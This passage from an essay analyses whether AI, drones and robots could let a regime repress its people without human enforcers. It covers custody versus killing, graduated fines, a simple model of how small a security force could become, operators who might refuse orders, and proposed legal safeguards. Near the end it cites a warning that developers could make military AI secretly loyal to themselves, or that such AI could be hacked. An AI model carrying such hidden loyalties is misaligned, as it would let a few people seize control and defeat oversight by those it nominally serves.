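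That may be enough for a coup. The report notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, if they could stop other forces from intervening. Governing afterwards takes years and involves taxes, courts and prisons. The report predicts that AI workers will do that work too and make strikes ineffective. If the report is right about the robots, the difference between killing and custody will eventually stop mattering to a ruler. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But cheaper robots won't help a police force until they can hold on to a struggling person.

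### What a regime that can only destroy cannot do

Suppose software identifies a woman organising a strike at a power station. A regime that can use destructive force but can't detain people can watch, threaten or kill her. It can phone her and ask who else is involved, but it can't hold her until she answers, and if it kills her, it loses whatever she knew.

A regime without human enforcers also has trouble punishing people by degrees. The economist George Stigler used the term "marginal deterrence" for the principle that a worse offence should bring a worse punishment. If the penalty for attending a meeting is death, someone on the way there risks no worse punishment by bringing a gun. Injuring people instead of killing them would let the regime vary the punishment somewhat, but injuries are hard to control from the air and may leave a worker unable to work.

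The regime needs workers to run the power station. A drone over the gate may stop them from marching, but it can't easily tell whether they are doing repairs carefully. The regime would also have to settle disputes over land, debts and market stalls in the surrounding district. Software could take statements from both sides and announce a decision through a loudspeaker, but if the loser refused to move his stall, the drone could only hurt him or leave him there.

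One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that no number of robots could secure mines in occupied territory against a truly hostile population unless the regime was willing to kill or displace everyone living there. He was answering someone who thought that rulers would care less about the population's support as raw materials and robots became more useful to them than people. Another participant suggests that the two sides mostly agree about how repression works, but disagree about whether a regime would really kill or displace a whole population.

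The objection is weaker if the regime can choose its victims precisely. A drone with facial recognition might kill one named organiser and leave the neighbours unharmed, so they would have a reason to obey that the residents of a shelled village don't have. But a precise weapon doesn't help if the list of targets is poor. Xinjiang's software flagged more than 24,000 people in one week, some probably for trivial reasons. Killing everyone on that list would have been a massacre, and no official could later have released anyone listed by mistake.

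### Fear and self-policing

One reply is that the regime would seldom have to kill anyone, because frightened people police themselves. There is good evidence that fear can replace much of what enforcers do. Alim stayed at home in Xinjiang after two alarms, and the shootings in Iran in January 2026 helped empty the streets of cities where most residents had not been shot at. But Alim was afraid of being detained again. A regime without cells would have to make people fear death for things that now get them a night at a police station, and it would occasionally have to carry out the threat.

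Arendt argued that terror works best when people are too isolated to organise. In the police states she described, people stayed isolated because anyone they met might be an informer. Many of these human informers had their own reasons for reporting a neighbour or keeping quiet. Software that monitors messages and calls could have some of the same effect, since people who expect to be monitored stop confiding in one another. A regime might therefore use fear and surveillance to prevent most open opposition with very few enforcers.

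Threats enforced by machines work less well when the regime wants people to do something. Staying indoors is easy to do and easy to check from the air, while teaching a class or reporting a harvest honestly is neither. Fear could keep striking power station workers off the streets, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone reported a cracked turbine. Frightened officials also conceal bad news. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported huge harvests that didn't exist, partly because they feared punishment for telling the truth. The state took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

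### Penalties instead of cells

Fines, travel bans and frozen accounts let a regime punish by degrees, which drones do not. AI would also make these penalties cheaper to administer. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and expects cheap AI labour to let them enforce the law selectively against opponents. Tokson thinks that surveillance could eventually produce grounds for arresting almost anyone, if only for speeding or jaywalking. Instead of arresting people, a government could fine them, raise the fine each time, then suspend their driving licence, then freeze their bank account, all without sending anyone to their home.

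This answers much of the objection about custody. Many people who are now jailed for a few days could be penalised by text message instead, and the regime would keep their labour. But Georgia's government turned to detention when protesters kept blocking the road, and Iran sent patrols back onto its streets.

Harsher penalties would not necessarily solve this problem, because people help one another. Suppose a regime stops 1,000 organisers from buying food, and each has ten friends or relatives willing to share theirs. To make the penalty work, the regime has to threaten up to 10,000 helpers, who have friends and relatives of their own. It is then punishing people for whom they know, and giving many of them a new grievance. If the helpers give in, an organiser who still refuses to surrender will starve, and the penalty becomes a slow form of killing, with the same limits as killing by drone.

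### A regime that no longer needs its people's labour

All of this matters less to a ruler who doesn't need anyone to work. Smith compared his Robot Lords to governments that live off oil and other natural resources. Kulveit and colleagues develop the comparison. States have historically depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and voluntary compliance, and those that live on oil revenue have less need to listen to them. If AI systems produced most of a country's income, its government could become similarly independent of its citizens.

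Such a regime would not need to keep workers or govern districts. It could frighten people away from the places it cared about and ignore them elsewhere, or it could kill them. The difficulty of automating custody would then not protect the population, which makes this the most frightening of the replies.

It also depends on the most demanding assumption about technology, that machines could run the mines, farms and power stations, and build and repair other machines, with almost no human help. A regime that still needed a tenth of the population would have to keep those people, and the families and friends they cared about, alive and reasonably cooperative. In his talk, Gartzke made an exception for this sort of dependence because he thought a government can't force people to do good knowledge work and so has to reward them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly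 all such work, which would remove the exception.

Today's oil states offer mixed evidence. Oil production employs few people, yet Gulf governments spend heavily on public jobs and subsidies for their citizens. This may show that rulers prefer to buy loyalty even when they don't need labour. Smith would say they pay because repression is still expensive, and that they will pay less as it gets cheaper. We can't tell which explanation is right until some government has a cheaper way to repress its citizens.

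A regime prepared to kill on that scale would still face risks. Survivors with nothing to lose could sabotage pipelines and power lines, foreign governments might intervene, and the ruler's own officials might fear that he would eventually stop needing them. If the regime killed or drove out most of the population, it would control the country's land and resources but have few people left to rule.

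### A small, well-paid force

A regime could also use machines for most enforcement and a smaller number of people for the rest. A commenter on Duck of Minerva, replying to Roff, suggested that even if riot-control robots needed a lot of human supervision, the operators could be fewer than today's riot police and would not have to risk their lives. Palladium's *War by Other Means* predicts that governments will rely on a much smaller pool of people for both labour and war, which would weaken an important source of political power.

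A simple model shows how much smaller the force might get. Let N be the number of enforcers a regime has now, c the share of their hours that goes into tasks nobody can automate, and m the number of times more that one person gets done in all the other tasks with the help of machines. The regime then needs

N × (c + (1 − c)/m) people.

Take a force of 40,000 and machines that multiply output per person by 20. If half of the hours go into tasks that can't be automated, the regime needs

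40,000 × (0.5 + 0.5/20) = 21,000 people.

If only a tenth do, it needs

40,000 × (0.1 + 0.9/20) = 5,800 people.

| Share of hours that can't be automated (c) | m = 5 | m = 20 | Other tasks need nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24,000 | 21,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.3 | 17,600 | 13,400 | 12,000 |
| 0.1 | 11,200 | 5,800 | 4,000 |

If c is high, improving the machines soon makes little further difference. With c at 0.5, going from machines that multiply output by 20 to machines that need no people reduces the number of people required by only another 1,000. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program can gain from speeding up only part of it.

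The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured c for a real security force. The model also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but in Xinjiang better surveillance created more work for guards. The Chinese hiring data are weak evidence of the opposite effect.

Technology alone doesn't determine c, because a regime can choose to hold fewer people. Suppose that in the force of 40,000, the hours that can't be automated all go into arrests, searches and guarding prisoners, and add up to the work of 20,000 people. The regime then replaces half of that custody with automatic fines and threats. What remains is the work of 30,000 people, a third of it custodial, so it needs

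30,000 × (1/3 + (2/3)/20) = 11,000 people.

The regime has cut its force from 21,000 to 11,000 without any improvement in robots. If it gave up custody altogether, it would need only 1,000 people, but it would have all the problems of a regime that can't hold anyone. Changing custody policy is probably the quicker way to a small force, because a government could do that much sooner than engineers could build a robot that makes arrests.

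A smaller force is easier to keep loyal. Ignoring the cost of the machines, a regime could divide the payroll of the original 40,000 among 5,800 people and pay each nearly seven times as much. It could also hire more selectively, choosing people who expected to lose everything if it fell. But if each round-the-clock post takes about five people, only about 1,200 of the 5,800 would be on duty at any moment. That might be enough for routine arrests in a frightened city, but not for holding thousands of people after an uprising.

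The remaining officers might also get worse at their jobs. In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, the law professor Elizabeth Joh warns that officers will lose core skills as automation replaces some traditional policing. An officer who spends most days watching screens gets little practice at calming an angry man or handcuffing him safely, yet would face mostly difficult cases if machines took the easy ones.

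This is the most realistic of the four replies, because it doesn't need a machine that can do everything. But the regime would still have thousands of human enforcers, and a mass refusal among them could matter.

### Technicians and operators who might refuse

Automation lets a ruler employ fewer enforcers, but the regime then depends more on each one who remains. In the example with 5,800 people, 4,000 do work that can't be automated, and the other 1,800 run machines that do what 36,000 people used to do. Each operator therefore replaces 20 enforcers, so if 180 operators stopped work, the regime would lose as much as if 3,600 of its old enforcers had walked out.

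Operators might refuse orders, but the commenter who proposed the smaller force thought they would be easier to control than riot police. Digital records would show what each operator did, and if they worked in a few buildings, a small number of armed loyalists could watch many unarmed operators. The operators also wouldn't face a crowd in person that could shame them or win them over.

People who kill from a distance can still have a conscience, though. In 2015 four former members of the US Air Force's drone programme told President Obama in an open letter that the programme's killing of innocent civilians was fuelling terrorism. But they spoke out after they had done the work and left, which would have been too late to help anyone in Dhaka or Tehran.

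Skilled workers have sometimes had a large effect by refusing to work together as a group. In late 1978, tens of thousands of Iranian oil workers went on strike and stopped most of the country's oil production. The shah sent troops to the oil fields, but he couldn't easily replace the people who knew how to run them, and he left the country in January 1979. The revolution already had millions of supporters, so it is hard to say how much the oil workers would have achieved alone.

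Mechanics may be better placed than operators to refuse quietly. The robot that held a position in Ukraine needed servicing every two days. A mechanic who reports a faulty battery may be honest or stalling, and a commander who can't repair the robot himself will struggle to tell which.

A regime that imports its machines also depends on people abroad. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth several million dollars from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya. When people there tried to use it, they found that somebody had locked it remotely. A foreign supplier could do the same to police robots, or stop sending parts and software updates. Rulers who expect this will prefer suppliers from countries whose governments don't object to how they use the machines.

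AI might eventually do the technicians' work too. Forethought warns that the people who build the AI might make it secretly loyal to themselves, or that somebody might hack it. A ruler who can't inspect his own robots has to trust whoever trained them. He would no longer have to fear that thousands of soldiers might refuse orders, but a few developers could take control of his whole army.

### Laws that keep people involved

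Forethought's report proposes rules that would preserve some possibility of refusal. The rules would ban AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only a human army could put down an insurrection. They would also prevent any one person from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup, perhaps by requiring several officials to approve a large operation or by having different officers each command a small group of machines. Several independent companies would supply the systems, and people would be able to shut them down with a simple remote switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. The AI itself would be required to refuse illegal orders.

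Tokson's proposals are mainly for American courts, and they cover custody as well as killing. He argues that a police robot should never use deadly force to protect itself, since it is only property. Where deadly force might save a civilian, a human operator should normally direct it. Courts should also sharply limit robots' use of less harmful force and their searches of people, homes and cars. He would let police go back through camera footage after someone reported a crime, but would stop the software from generating crime reports on its own. Civilian boards could decide which crimes AI systems may police.

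In the model, rules like these keep c high. If the law requires a person to carry out every arrest and search, a ruler needs many enforcers however good the robots become. He may be able to repeal or ignore the law, especially if he already controls the courts. But if the police had never bought robots that could make arrests, he would still have to obtain them, test them and train people to run them, which would give opponents some warning. Forethought makes a similar point about its own rules. Many leaders seize power only when they see an easy opportunity, so even a safeguard that a determined ruler could remove might prevent some attempts.

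An instruction to obey the law would be hardest to apply during a crisis. In Seoul, a machine ordered to clear the chamber would have had to decide within a couple of hours whether to follow the order or respect parliament's right to vote down martial law. Colonel Kim Moon-sang delayed the helicopters by asking their purpose, which didn't require him to settle that question.
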